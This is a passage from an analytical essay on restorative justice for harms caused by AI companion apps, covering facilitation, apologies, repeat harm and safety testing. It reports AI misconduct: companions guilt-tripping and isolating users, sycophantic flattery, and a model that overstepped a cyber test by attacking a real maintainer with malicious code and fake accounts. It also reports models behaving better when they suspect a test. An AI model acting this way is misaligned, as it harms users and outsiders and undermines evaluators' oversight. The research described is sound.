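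A sample of sixteen volunteers can't show how common this is, and some characters came with difficult personalities. The possessive one, created by another user, was based on a book character with a mental illness. Still, to the woman who repeatedly ran into the paywall, a button offering reconciliation would have looked much like what the app was already selling.

A manipulated person can still make some decisions. The farewell tactics delayed people by a minute or two, which is very different from controlling a decision they think about for a month. The user may also have good reasons to stay, such as comfort on bad nights, and people often reconcile with friends who have treated them badly. A fairer test is whether she still wants to stay once she knows how the pleas came about and has had some time without them.

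She needs both the knowledge and the time. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulation by chatbots, cites earlier research in which people recognised a manipulative design and still reported that it influenced them. So telling her that Jessie's plea was a standard message may not stop the same plea from working on her the next evening.

### The objections from partner abuse

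The closest human case is violence by an intimate partner, where the victim may love, fear and depend on the person who harmed her. Many feminist scholars and victims' advocates have opposed restorative justice in such cases for three main reasons.

They worry about coercion, because a woman may agree to a meeting on her partner's orders and then say whatever will keep her safe that night. A facilitator could easily miss a threat that only she would recognise, such as a particular look. They also worry that a process designed to produce an agreement will press her to forgive, especially if relatives want the couple to stay together. Finally, an apology may mean very little, because, as the Australian criminologist Julie Stubbs has pointed out, abusive men often apologise as part of the pattern of abuse. The American law professor Donna Coker uses the term "cheap justice" for a process that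 relies too heavily on apologies.

Chatbots already make something like an empty apology. The woman with the possessive AI companion told Chen and Hiniker that she had ordered it to stop making sexual remarks. It answered, "No, no, I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and then started again.

Supporters reply that the usual response also takes decisions away from the victim. In the United States, that response often means arrest, an order forbidding contact, and a group course for the offender (a batterer intervention programme). *Restorative Justice for Domestic Violence Offenders*, a draft report of a trial in Utah, cites research in which 30% to 50% of offenders drop out of these courses, and argues that there is little evidence they reduce violence. Some women want the abuse to stop without ending the relationship, and others have children with the man and will have to deal with him for years. Coker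 herself saw promise in Navajo peacemaking, partly because it can bring a woman material help.

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Restorative justice conferencing for domestic and family violence and sexual violence* evaluated a scheme in the Australian Capital Territory and found high satisfaction. It also found that victims could meet some of their needs even when the offender took little part. However, the researchers interviewed only 16 participants, and they would have missed any woman whose partner had frightened her out of applying.

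The critics are right that a victim's agreement proves little if the abuser can influence it. This is a strong reason not to ask her in front of him, but a much weaker reason never to ask her.

### Circles of Peace

The best evidence on whether restorative justice can work in these cases comes from three studies of Circles of Peace, an American programme. A trained "circle keeper" meets the offender weekly, ideally with a community volunteer and people who support the offender. They draw up a plan for changing the offender's behaviour and check progress against it. The victim may attend all, some or none of the sessions, and may bring a supporter.

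*The next generation of court-mandated domestic violence treatment* (Mills, Barocas and Ariel, 2013) reports the first trial, which randomly assigned 152 cases in Nogales, Arizona, to circles or to a standard batterer programme. Rearrests for domestic violence did not differ significantly between the two groups over two years. The paper concludes that circles did no worse than the standard programme, but the trial was small and many people dropped out, so it could have missed a difference in either direction.

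The second, in Salt Lake City, had more encouraging results. Utah law required offenders to complete 12 weeks of treatment without their victims before any joint sessions, so researchers compared 18 weeks of the standard course with 12 weeks of the course followed by six weeks of circles. Among 222 offenders, the group with circles had 53% fewer new arrests over two years and a 52% lower score for the severity of the offences.

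The 53% figure is adjusted for earlier arrests, of which the circles group had more. In the draft's unadjusted figures, the circles group averaged 0.37 new arrests per person and the standard group 0.60, a difference of 38%. One person accounted for 14 of the standard group's roughly 58 arrests, and without that person the difference would shrink to about 19%. The result is still promising, but it depends heavily on a few people who offended repeatedly.

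A newer analysis, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Restorative Justice Intervention for Domestic Violence Crimes* (Barocas, Shimizu and Yang, 2026), covers only violence between intimate partners. It compared 16 weeks of the standard course with 12 weeks of the course plus four weeks of circles, among 274 offenders in Utah. The group with circles had 37.8% fewer new offences over two years and a 37.4% lower severity score. This makes a chance result less likely, but Barocas also worked on the earlier trials, and no team without a stake in the programme has repeated them yet.

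These studies don't show that meeting the victim helped. Some victims never attended, because the relationship had ended or they didn't want to. Offenders in the circles also got individual attention while the others met in a group, which may explain part of the difference. The Salt Lake City researchers used official records and didn't survey victims. Fewer arrests could mean less violence, but a woman who has sat in a circle with her partner might also be less willing to call the police on him.

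The order of events may be the most useful part for AI companions. The offender had to begin changing before the victim could join, and his treatment continued whether or not she came. A provider could likewise remove the farewell pleas before inviting the user to take part, and keep them out even if the user declines.

### How far the comparison goes

An AI companion can't hit anyone, take the children or stop paying the rent. Many precautions in partner-violence cases exist because a victim can be killed for speaking honestly, and it would insult those victims to equate an app that guilt-trips its users with a violent partner.

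In other ways the companion has more access to the user than a violent partner who has moved out. It is available at any hour and can message the user first. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI companion sent her notifications such as "Hey, where are you?" while she was visiting her human boyfriend. Another participant had deleted her companion, and when she logged back in years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

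The companion may also have a year of the user's private conversations to draw on. It can bring up a detail she mentioned months ago, which participants in the study experienced as a sign of care. If it brought up the same detail while pleading with her to stay, she could find it much harder to refuse. The provider has those conversations too, and a user who fears what will happen to them may agree to a friendly meeting to avoid antagonising the company. The provider is also more able to retaliate than the character is, since it could close her account, delete her history or withhold a refund.

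Consent is easier to protect in one respect when the manipulator is an AI companion rather than a person. The provider can quickly switch off the companion's pleading messages and notifications for two weeks, whereas no court can make a manipulative husband stop being persuasive for that long.

### Children and people in crisis

All the farewell experiments involved adults, and De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents as a question for future research. A child generally can't make a binding agreement with a company, so a parent has to consent. The parent's consent isn't enough, because the child may have told the companion things about that parent. A 15-year-old should be able to refuse a meeting that her parents want, and to keep her chats from them unless the chats reveal a danger to her.

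The aim of repair should also be narrower for children. A provider can explain, apologise and compensate without inviting the child back to the companion, and New York will soon forbid chatbots from claiming personal relationships with minors in any case. Parents shouldn't have to accept an apology to get the records of what a chatbot told their child.

A person who is suicidal or losing touch with reality should first get support from a clinician who doesn't work for the provider, and shouldn't have to decide anything about repair while in crisis. Allan Brooks would probably have agreed to continue if OpenAI had asked him during the weeks when he believed he had made mathematical discoveries. Meanwhile, the provider should preserve the chats and suspend any deadline. Character.AI's users had 13 days to object to the sale of their data, and someone in crisis could easily be in hospital for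 that long.

Delay is risky if the user also relies on the companion to cope at night. The clinician may let contact continue temporarily with the pleas turned off, since an abrupt loss could make the crisis worse. The provider shouldn't later cite this safety measure as proof that the user had forgiven the company.

### A decision outside the app

A safer process for an adult such as the lonely user might begin with the provider admitting in writing that its app sent the pleas, explaining why, and turning them off. Someone independent of the company would then contact her by phone or email and explain her choices. She would have at least two weeks before anyone asked for an answer, and she could talk it over with a friend. The companion would not be allowed to mention the matter.

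The two weeks are a guess, since no study has tested how long the influence of a year of pleas lasts. Some users would reasonably resent a compulsory break from their companion, because the company did the manipulating. The waiting period should therefore apply to the company's request and leave her free to use the app. The independent person could suggest a few days away from it, but shouldn't require them.

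When she does answer, she should be able to answer three separate questions: whether she wants an explanation, whether she wants to meet someone from the company, and whether she wants to keep the companion. A single "yes" to repair wouldn't show which of these she wants. She might want to question the product manager and never speak to Jessie again. Her refund, her chat history and her right to sue shouldn't depend on any of her answers, and the company should treat no reply as a no.

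She could also choose repair without the company taking part. From 2002, a project in Hawaii, with help from the International Institute for Restorative Practices, offered a restorative process to victims whose offenders took no part. One robbery victim said six months later that it had helped her to stop worrying about the crime, though that is only one person's account. Because this option avoids renewed contact, it suits a user who wants to be heard and doesn't trust herself around the app.

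To test whether these safeguards work, researchers could randomly assign harmed users to either a neutral invitation inside the app or the slower process outside it. Three months later, they would ask everyone, including those who had declined, whether they would make the same choice again. They would also check whether participants had understood that they could refuse without losing anything.

A lower acceptance rate outside the app doesn't by itself show whether the slower process helped users. Suppose 80 of 100 users accept inside the app and 30 of them later regret it, leaving 50 who are glad they agreed. If 55 of 100 accept outside the app and five regret it, 50 are still glad and 25 fewer people regret their decision. But if only 40 accept and five regret it, 35 are glad, so the delay may have kept 15 people from a repair they would have valued. In that case, researchers should try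 a shorter wait or an easier way to reply before concluding that the users who didn't accept never wanted repair.

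## Who could run the process fairly

If a harmed user accepts the invitation, a restorative justice facilitator has to prepare her and the company separately, keep the meeting safe, and check months later that the company kept its promises.

### From the offer to the final check

RJ4All's *Implementing Restorative Justice in youth justice settings* (2026) is a recent guide to that work. The Restorative Justice for All International Institute developed it with ten youth justice services in England and Wales, so it assumes that a child caused the harm, but most of the procedure would suit adults. A case goes roughly like this:

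1. *Offer.* The facilitator explains the process to each side in neutral language, declares any conflict of interest and promises no particular result. If the person who caused the harm denies responsibility, the process stops.
2. *Preparation.* Before a direct meeting, the facilitator sees each participant separately, face to face, at least once. They discuss what happened, what the participant needs, and which words or gestures might signal a threat. A complex case needs two facilitators.
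3. *Risk assessment.* The facilitator writes down the risks, how to reduce them, and why the meeting should or shouldn't go ahead. This includes the risk of doing nothing, and the facilitator keeps the document up to date until the case closes.
4. *Meeting.* Both sides agree in writing on a neutral venue. The facilitator plans the arrivals, the exits and a room for breaks, then guides the conversation from what happened to how it affected people and what would help. If it becomes unsafe, the facilitator stops it.
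5. *Agreement.* The participants decide what should happen next. The facilitator records it and gives everyone a copy. Offenders signed the agreement in the conferences that Sherman and colleagues reviewed, but RJ4All stresses that such agreements normally aren't legally binding.
6. *Monitoring.* The facilitator settles who will check each promise and when, stays in touch with both sides, and refers them to other services if they need more help.

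RJ4All tells facilitators never to require or prompt an apology. If an apology comes anyway, they can ask how it differs from earlier ones that changed nothing. This question is useful to anyone whose AI companion has apologised many times.

Programmes with more restorative features seem to do better at reducing reoffending, although the evidence is thin. If each extra feature lowers the odds of reoffending by 7.4%, as Skinner and colleagues estimated, a programme with eight features would have about 32% lower odds than one with three. They found this link only when they counted everyone assigned to a programme, and not among the young people who took part. This may be because careful preparation mainly stops people from dropping out.

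The review also collected interviews, in which staff blamed short-term funding for high turnover. One programme kept changing coordinators, and a court administrator said there were "too many philosophies working there". Interviewees also wanted training for the people who refer cases, and one reported that police officers were telling victims not to waste their time. At an AI company, the person who answers the first complaint would have the same influence over whether a user takes part. Allan Brooks got largely generic replies from OpenAI's support team, and a user in his position would probably never hear that a meeting was possible.

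### A companion that discouraged friendships

Suppose Nadia has talked to an AI companion named Theo every evening for eight months. Whenever she mentions plans with friends, Theo tells her they don't really know her, or that it was looking forward to a night in. She cancels so often that her oldest friend, Leila, stops inviting her. When Nadia complains, the company admits what Theo did and turns off the behaviour before anyone asks her to a meeting.

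| Chair | Who sits in it | What they bring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed user | Nadia | The chats she chooses to share and a list of the evenings she cancelled |
| Supporter | Her sister | Company, and someone to leave with if Nadia wants to stop |
| Another person harmed | Leila, if she and Nadia both want this | Her own account of the eight months |
| Responsible party | The head of Theo's product team, who can order changes | Theo's instructions and version history, internal test results, similar complaints, and the team's targets for time spent in the app |
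| Technical witness | An engineer who worked on Theo | A plain explanation, which an outside engineer has checked against the records |
| Facilitators | Two people from outside the company | The risk assessment and a blank agreement |

Theo does not take part, because its messages could draw Nadia back in while she is trying to think, and because nobody could hold it to an agreement.

During preparation, the facilitator might learn that Nadia dreads hearing strangers read her chats aloud, and get everyone to agree that only she may quote them. If the product head plans to open by pointing out that most users love Theo, the facilitator could ask him how that would sound to Leila.

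At the meeting, the engineer explains that the team had instructed Theo to act as if it wanted to be the user's favourite company. The team had measured how long people stayed in the app but had never tested what Theo said about their friends. Leila describes the birthday that Nadia missed. The agreement might then contain these terms:

- Within two weeks, the company sends Nadia a written explanation that she can show to her friends.
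- It refunds eight months of subscription and pays for ten sessions with a counsellor she chooses.
- It removes the instruction from every character. An outside tester then runs 500 scripted chats in which the user mentions plans with friends, and publishes the share of replies that discourage them.
- Nadia decides whether to export or delete her chat history, and the company sends her no messages inviting her back.
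- A named employee is responsible for each promise. The facilitator checks after one, three and six months, and reports missed deadlines to the regulator.

### Where the procedure breaks down

This version of the case depends on the company admitting responsibility. The company might instead argue that another user created Theo's personality, or that the problem came from a model it licensed from a supplier. The facilitator could invite the supplier too, but each company might truthfully answer that the other controls part of what caused the harm. The conference cannot go ahead if neither accepts responsibility.

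The records may also disappoint Nadia. The company might have replaced the version of the model that talked to her, and even complete logs show what Theo wrote but not why. The company may be unable to answer her main question. The facilitator should find out whether it can during preparation, so that Nadia can decide whether a meeting is still worth her time.

With a company, unlike with a burglar, the people responsible for keeping an agreement can change. Within six months, the product head may have changed jobs and a new owner may have bought the app. The bidder for Character.AI wanted a court order freeing it from liability for earlier conversations. Nadia would therefore do better to get the money at the meeting and have a lawyer turn the other promises into a contract. RJ4All's guide allows the parties to make an agreement binding if they do so explicitly.

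The imbalance of power is also greater than in most youth cases. The company has lawyers, engineers and a copy of everything Nadia told Theo. RJ4All asks facilitators to point out such imbalances, but pointing them out doesn't give Nadia an expert of her own. The outside engineer should answer her questions as well as check the company's account.

### Apologies through a bot

Software has already passed on apologies in online disputes. In *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, Doan and Seering (2025) describe ApoloBot, which they built for Discord, a chat platform where volunteers moderate communities. A moderator mutes the offender with a command that also names the victim. The bot privately asks the victim whether they want an apology. If they do, it passes on the request and tells the offender that a suitable apology could end the mute. The moderator reviews what the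 offender writes, and the victim accepts or rejects it. If anyone declines or time runs out, the mute continues.

The researchers interviewed 16 moderators. Six installed the bot for four weeks, but only two used it, because the other four had no suitable case. One of the two said that people got on normally again after an apology but tended to stay unfriendly after an ordinary mute. This is a single moderator's impression, and the study didn't interview victims or offenders.

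The moderators thought the bot suited hurtful jokes and arguments between people who knew each other slightly. They thought it was wrong for scams or doxxing (publishing someone's private details), which need faster and stronger action. It also made little sense on servers where people ask one technical question and leave, or on very large ones where moderators have no time to weigh apologies. One moderator worried about victims who write a heartfelt request and get no reply. An AI provider that opened a form for requesting apologies would need enough staff to answer every request.

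ApoloBot's reward gives an offender who wants the mute lifted a reason to fake remorse, and a company that expected a smaller fine in return for meeting Nadia would have the same reason. RJ4All tells facilitators never to link the offer of restorative justice to a lighter sanction, so that people can consent without pressure or incentive.

The study supports using software to send invitations, track deadlines and deliver messages. It doesn't support using a chatbot to judge whether Nadia is ready for a meeting, because human moderators made the judgments on Discord.

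### When repair means keeping the customer

A companion could also start the repair by itself. Sedoshkin (2025), in *Relationship Management System*, proposes software that looks for signs of a declining relationship and then starts a "recovery" conversation. After each session it calculates a risk score from 0 to 10:

*R* = 3.0*T* + 2.5*E* + 2.0*F* + 1.5*A* + 1.0*C*

*T*, *E* and *F* measure falls in the user's trust, engagement and frequency of sessions. *A* measures how much she avoids certain topics, and *C* measures conflict. Each runs from 0 to 1. An overall score of 6 or more starts a recovery conversation, and one below 2 counts as healthy.

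Suppose Nadia begins to see Leila again. She opens the app much less often, puts less into her chats and never mentions her friends to Theo. If *E*, *F* and *A* all reach 1, her score is 2.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 6, even though she trusts Theo as much as before and they haven't argued. Theo would then try to restore the relationship just as she was getting her friends back.

If she argues with Theo about her friends every night but trusts it and uses it as much as ever, her score is at most 1, and the software classes the relationship as healthy.

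Sedoshkin includes some safeguards. Critical incidents have a separate procedure with an immediate apology, a pause and a concrete change. Users can opt out of recovery messages, and the companion makes only one attempt at a "Win-Back" conversation with a user who has almost left, then stops if she doesn't reply. But a recovery counts as a success if the trust score rises by half a point or the engagement score by two points within three to seven days, even if the companion is still doing what hurt her.

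The paper reports that users left at a 38% lower rate because of the software (a hazard ratio of 0.62). It omits the number of participants, and its text and tables disagree on several results, so it is poor evidence that the software works. It is better evidence that a designer can easily confuse repair with customer retention. If Nadia got an honest explanation and left for good, the software would record a failure, but a facilitator could be satisfied with the outcome.

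Users who withdraw from an app may be hurt, and some harmed users will never complain. To reach them, a provider could send every user the same neutral notice about how to report a problem, however much they use the app. Nobody should judge or pay a facilitator by how many users come back.

### Choosing the facilitator

No study has compared the possible facilitators for AI harms, so the ratings below are judgments.

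| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Access to logs | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | None, since the case is about its own behaviour | Good at summaries, untested at judging risk or readiness | Whatever the provider connects | Almost unlimited |
| Provider's support staff | Low | Know the product, but would need training as facilitators | Full, if managers allow it | Large |
| Ombudsman | High, if a levy on all providers funds the office | Could hire and train specialists | Good, with a legal right to demand records | Moderate |
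| Clinician | High, if the company doesn't pay | Strong on distress, weak on software | Only what the user shares | Small |
| Regulator's mediator | High, though the company may fear that its admissions will reach enforcement staff | Strong on negotiation | Good, where the law lets the regulator demand documents | Small |
| User group | Independent of the company, but on the user's side | Understands attachment; training varies | Only what members share | Varies |

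An ombudsman, an official who handles complaints against companies, looks like the best choice to run the meetings. Where no ombudsman exists, a regulator's mediator would be a reasonable substitute, provided that enforcement staff can't see the mediator's notes. A clinician could still advise on risk, a user group could find supporters for people who have nobody to bring, and the provider's staff would supply records and answer questions.

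Independence also depends on who pays. In Britain, the Post Office wrongly accused branch operators of theft because Horizon, Fujitsu's faulty accounting software, showed money missing. The Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2026) describes a restorative programme that the department set up with the Post Office and Fujitsu. The Restorative Justice Council, an independent organisation, runs the programme, but all three bodies responsible for the harm pay for it.

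The Council engaged with over 250 people during a pilot that ended in March 2026, according to Post Office's *Restorative Justice Council launches national independent programme for Horizon Scandal*. Those affected can meet representatives of any of the three bodies or exchange letters instead. The Council also planned to prepare the organisations, Asian Trader reported. Victims may ask for a particular person, such as the former Post Office chief executive Paula Vennells, but BBC News' *Post Office justice measures could include special stamp for victims* notes that former executives can refuse.

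This is the closest precedent for Nadia's meeting, because the maker of the software takes part. Its weak point is funding, since a facilitator may hesitate to upset the organisations that pay for it. The programme has money for an initial five years, which protects it better than a yearly contract would. A levy on all AI companion providers would protect an ombudsman better still, because no single company could threaten to withdraw its funding.

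### Which harms need a meeting

If an app with 10 million users seriously harmed one in 1,000 of them each year, there would be 10,000 cases a year. The Sentencing Project's *Restorative Justice Diversion* estimates that perhaps 150 restorative programmes in the United States divert young people from court, and many serve fewer than 25 a year. At 25 each, they would handle 3,750 cases a year.

Most harmed users will therefore need a standard remedy. If an app sent everyone the same guilt-tripping farewell, the provider can remove the message and send every recipient an explanation and a fixed refund. Recipients should not have to prove that they felt guilty to qualify.

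A process run by a person makes more sense when the harm was serious and the right remedy depends on the user's circumstances. Nadia lost friends, and the company can't find out through a form letter what would help her get them back. The same applies to someone who spent weeks in a delusion, or to the family of a child whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. If anyone is still in danger, emergency help comes first. Where many people suffered the same serious harm, a facilitator could prepare eight or ten of them to meet the company together.

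The wording of a message doesn't reliably show how much harm it did. One plea from Jessie might call for the standard remedy, while a year of pleas that wrecked someone's sleep might justify a meeting. The provider shouldn't decide which cases justify a meeting, because it saves money whenever it classifies a harm as minor. Users should be able to ask the ombudsman for one directly.

### What a pilot would have to measure

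Blackshaw, Raws and colleagues (2026), in *Youth Restorative Justice Pilot Randomised Controlled Trial*, have planned a trial that an AI pilot could partly copy. They aim to recruit 376 cases from ten youth justice services and expect to deliver restorative justice in 113. Both sides consent before random assignment. The researchers will ask about satisfaction after six months and collect further questionnaires after twelve. They will also record costs, which none of the studies in Skinner and colleagues' review reported.

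In their draft survey, participants report whether they felt they had to take part, whether they were scared to say what they felt, whether the facilitator was fair, and whether the process made them feel better or worse. People in the comparison group answer questions about how the service handled their case. The comparison matters because a provider's standard remedy might satisfy users just as well for much less money.

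A pilot for AI harms could recruit 300 seriously harmed users whose providers had admitted responsibility. All would get the standard remedy, and a randomly chosen 200 would also be offered a meeting. An ombudsman's facilitators would run the process for 100 of them, and trained facilitators employed by the provider would do so for the other 100. Besides asking the survey questions, researchers would record who declined or dropped out, how distressed people were, how often they saw friends, what each case cost, and whether the provider met its deadlines. They would also record who kept using the app, but wouldn't count that as a success or a failure.

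If the provider's own facilitators did as well as an ombudsman on all of this, the ombudsman might not be worth the expense. But a friendly employee could earn high ratings while steering users towards weaker promises, so assessors who don't know who ran each meeting should also grade the agreements.

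## Whether a corrected AI system harms again

Nadia's agreement with the company included 500 scripted chats to check whether Theo still discouraged users from seeing their friends. If all 500 went well, she could reasonably conclude that the behaviour had become uncommon, but not that it had stopped. The result would apply only to the version of Theo that the tester had used.

### Why repeat harm differs from reoffending

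The conferences in the trials were meant to change offenders one at a time, but one chatbot model talks to millions of people, so a fault in it can reach all of them, and so can a correction. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put weekly users at 500 million that spring, so 0.15% would be about 750,000 people.

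A burglar who is ashamed of a break-in might also stop shoplifting, even if nobody mentioned shoplifting at the restorative justice conference. An AI system's correction doesn't come from remorse. Engineers change its training, its instructions or the filters around it, and the change may not extend far beyond the behaviour they had in mind. A later update can also bring the harm back by accident.

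It is easier to test whether a corrected AI system will harm again than whether a human offender will, because engineers can put the model in nearly the same situation 1,000 times and see what it does.

### How corrections work and fail

*Retraining* changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's responses to a prompt using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The change applies wherever the provider uses the new model, but it can also alter other behaviour. Anthropic trained its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to push back against users, and testers sometimes found this excessive. Anthropic reduced the tendency in the larger Opus 4.5, and thinks this is probably why Opus was worse at stopping flattery partway through a conversation.

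*Instructions* are quicker to change. A provider can add a line to the system prompt, the text that a model receives before every conversation, and have it working within hours. But the line protects only users of the product that includes it. A company that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own system prompt and can leave the line out. Models also sometimes fail to follow instructions.

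*Filters* are separate software that checks messages and intervenes, like the crisis detectors that show users a hotline number. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moves sensitive or emotional messages to another model "on a per-message basis", as Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025). This leaves the first model unchanged, so it responds as before to any message the filter misses.

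A provider can also *roll back* to an earlier version. This is the most reliable way to remove a new fault, but it brings back all the faults that later versions had fixed.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI changed an instruction and then rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT much more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's unusually detailed account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

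The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model further toward flattery.

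OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone, and none of the tests that a model had to pass before release checked for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Asking people whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, since people usually enjoy it. Steven Adler, who later analysed Allan Brooks's conversation, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy.

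OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for flattery, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to tell users about small updates.

The rollback was faster than a burglar could be expected to reform, but it removed only what the update had added. Brooks's three weeks of false reassurance from ChatGPT began in May, after the rollback. If OpenAI had told users at the end of April that it had fixed the flattery, the statement would have badly misled them about ChatGPT, even though it was true of the update.

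### Measurements from later models

Developers have since published before-and-after figures for several kinds of harm. The table shows the share of replies that met the developer's own standard in conversations designed to be difficult.

| Developer and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: mental health, such as psychosis or mania | GPT-5, August 2025: 27% | GPT-5, October 2025: 92% |
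| OpenAI: self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| OpenAI: emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% |
| Anthropic: suicide and self-harm, over several messages | Claude Opus 4.1: 56% | Claude Opus 4.5: 86% |
| Anthropic: suicide and self-harm, continuing a real conversation with an older Claude | Claude Opus 4.1: 36% | Claude Opus 4.5: 91% |

These are large improvements, but their size depends on how the developer measures them. On OpenAI's automated test, bad replies about emotional reliance fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%. The company estimates a reduction of about 80% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's found 42% fewer undesirable ones, though they disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time. They used a different baseline, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a provider that published only the automated test result would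 give too favourable an impression.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 for flattery in two ways and got very different results. In scripted scenarios graded by a second AI system, it scored 70% to 85% lower for flattery than Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic gave it real conversations with older models to continue, it changed course appropriately in only 10% of them. Haiku 4.5 did so in 37%. These low figures may be partly due to the sample, which Anthropic hadn't limited to conversations that had gone wrong. Still, a model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently already said. The second test better matches the situation of a user whose companion has flattered her for a year and stored the chats.

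Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automated grader found flattery in 9% of conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, but in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then wrote training scenarios based on the ways people pressed Claude to agree with them. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them. Anthropic tested the next models on real conversations in which earlier models had given in. Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training, because many other things changed between the two models.

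Newer models aren't always better, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model released that June, reports "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with them largely by changing the system prompt on its own website and left retraining for future models. Until then, other companies had to build protection into their own products. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reported that the model complied more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts telling it to assert falsehoods that seemed fairly harmless. "I need you" might well be one of these. If a company that makes AI companions had put that line in its system prompt, moving to the newer model could produce more pleas, even though neither company had decided to manipulate users more.

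No comparable figures exist for how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues measured each app once, so their audit can't show whether any of the five manipulative apps has improved.

### Running the harmful situation again

Anthropic's use of old conversations is a form of *replay testing*. Testers take a conversation that went wrong, cut it off just before the harm, and have both the old and new models continue it many times. The old model is the control. If it doesn't repeat the harm, a good result from the new model is very weak evidence that the correction worked, because the replay may have left out whatever caused the problem.

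The most thorough published replay concerns a different kind of harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026. Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The test ran with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards.

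Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task from a summary of Mythos 5's work just before it submitted the code. This time a simulator with no internet connection supplied the responses. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet once the summary included about four of these additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when stopped and asked directly, that attacking was off limits and would do harm. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

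A model's apology may not show that its conduct will change, because what a model says about its conduct can be a poor guide to what it does. A companion chatbot might agree that pleading with users to stay is manipulative and still plead the next time a user says goodbye. Testers should therefore rerun the goodbye conversation as well as ask the chatbot about it.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra handles difficult requests taken from real use more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model can improve on one kind of harm while getting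 worse on another.

#### Why better behaviour in a test may not last

Anthropic's retraining may not fully explain the fall in attacks from 60% to almost nothing, because the later models also suspected more often that they were being tested. In the reasoning that models write before they act, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models believed that nobody was testing them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) contrasts this caution with Anthropic's suggestion that better training may have contributed.

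An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a companion recognises 90% of test conversations and never manipulates the tester in those. It manipulates in 10% of all other conversations, including those with real users. The test would find manipulation in only 1% of its conversations, a tenth of the rate with real users.

A score of zero can also have more than one cause. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reason for stopping stated in its reasoning was practical obstacles rather than harm to anyone, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Similarly, a companion that has stopped pleading only because a filter blocks the words might start again if the provider removed the filter.

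In all these tests, the target was an outsider rather than the system's user, and nobody had become attached to the system. We therefore can't use the attack rates to estimate how often a companion would manipulate its user again. Test awareness is probably also a problem when testing companions, because a model that can recognise a cybersecurity exercise may also recognise a scripted goodbye.

Replaying real chats should help because they look less like tests. The user who stayed up past midnight could let an independent tester copy her conversations up to each goodbye and run them on both versions of Jessie. That would also show how the new version behaves after a year of shared history. But the tester can only simulate what she would have said next, so the replay is most reliable for Jessie's first reply.

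### What a clean record can prove

The number of tests a provider needs depends on how common the harm is. If a companion pleads with users to stay at 37% of goodbyes, the chance that it would go ten goodbyes without a plea if nothing had changed is only about 1%, so even a short test would give some evidence of whether the provider had changed anything. Rare harms, such as encouraging someone to attempt suicide, are much harder to rule out.

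Suppose one conversation in 10,000 does serious harm, and a user has 1,000 conversations over a few years. Her chance of getting through each one safely is 0.9999, so her chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5%. That leaves about a 9.5% chance of harm. If the provider makes the system ten times safer, her risk falls to about 1%, but among 10 million such users, about 100,000 would still be harmed.

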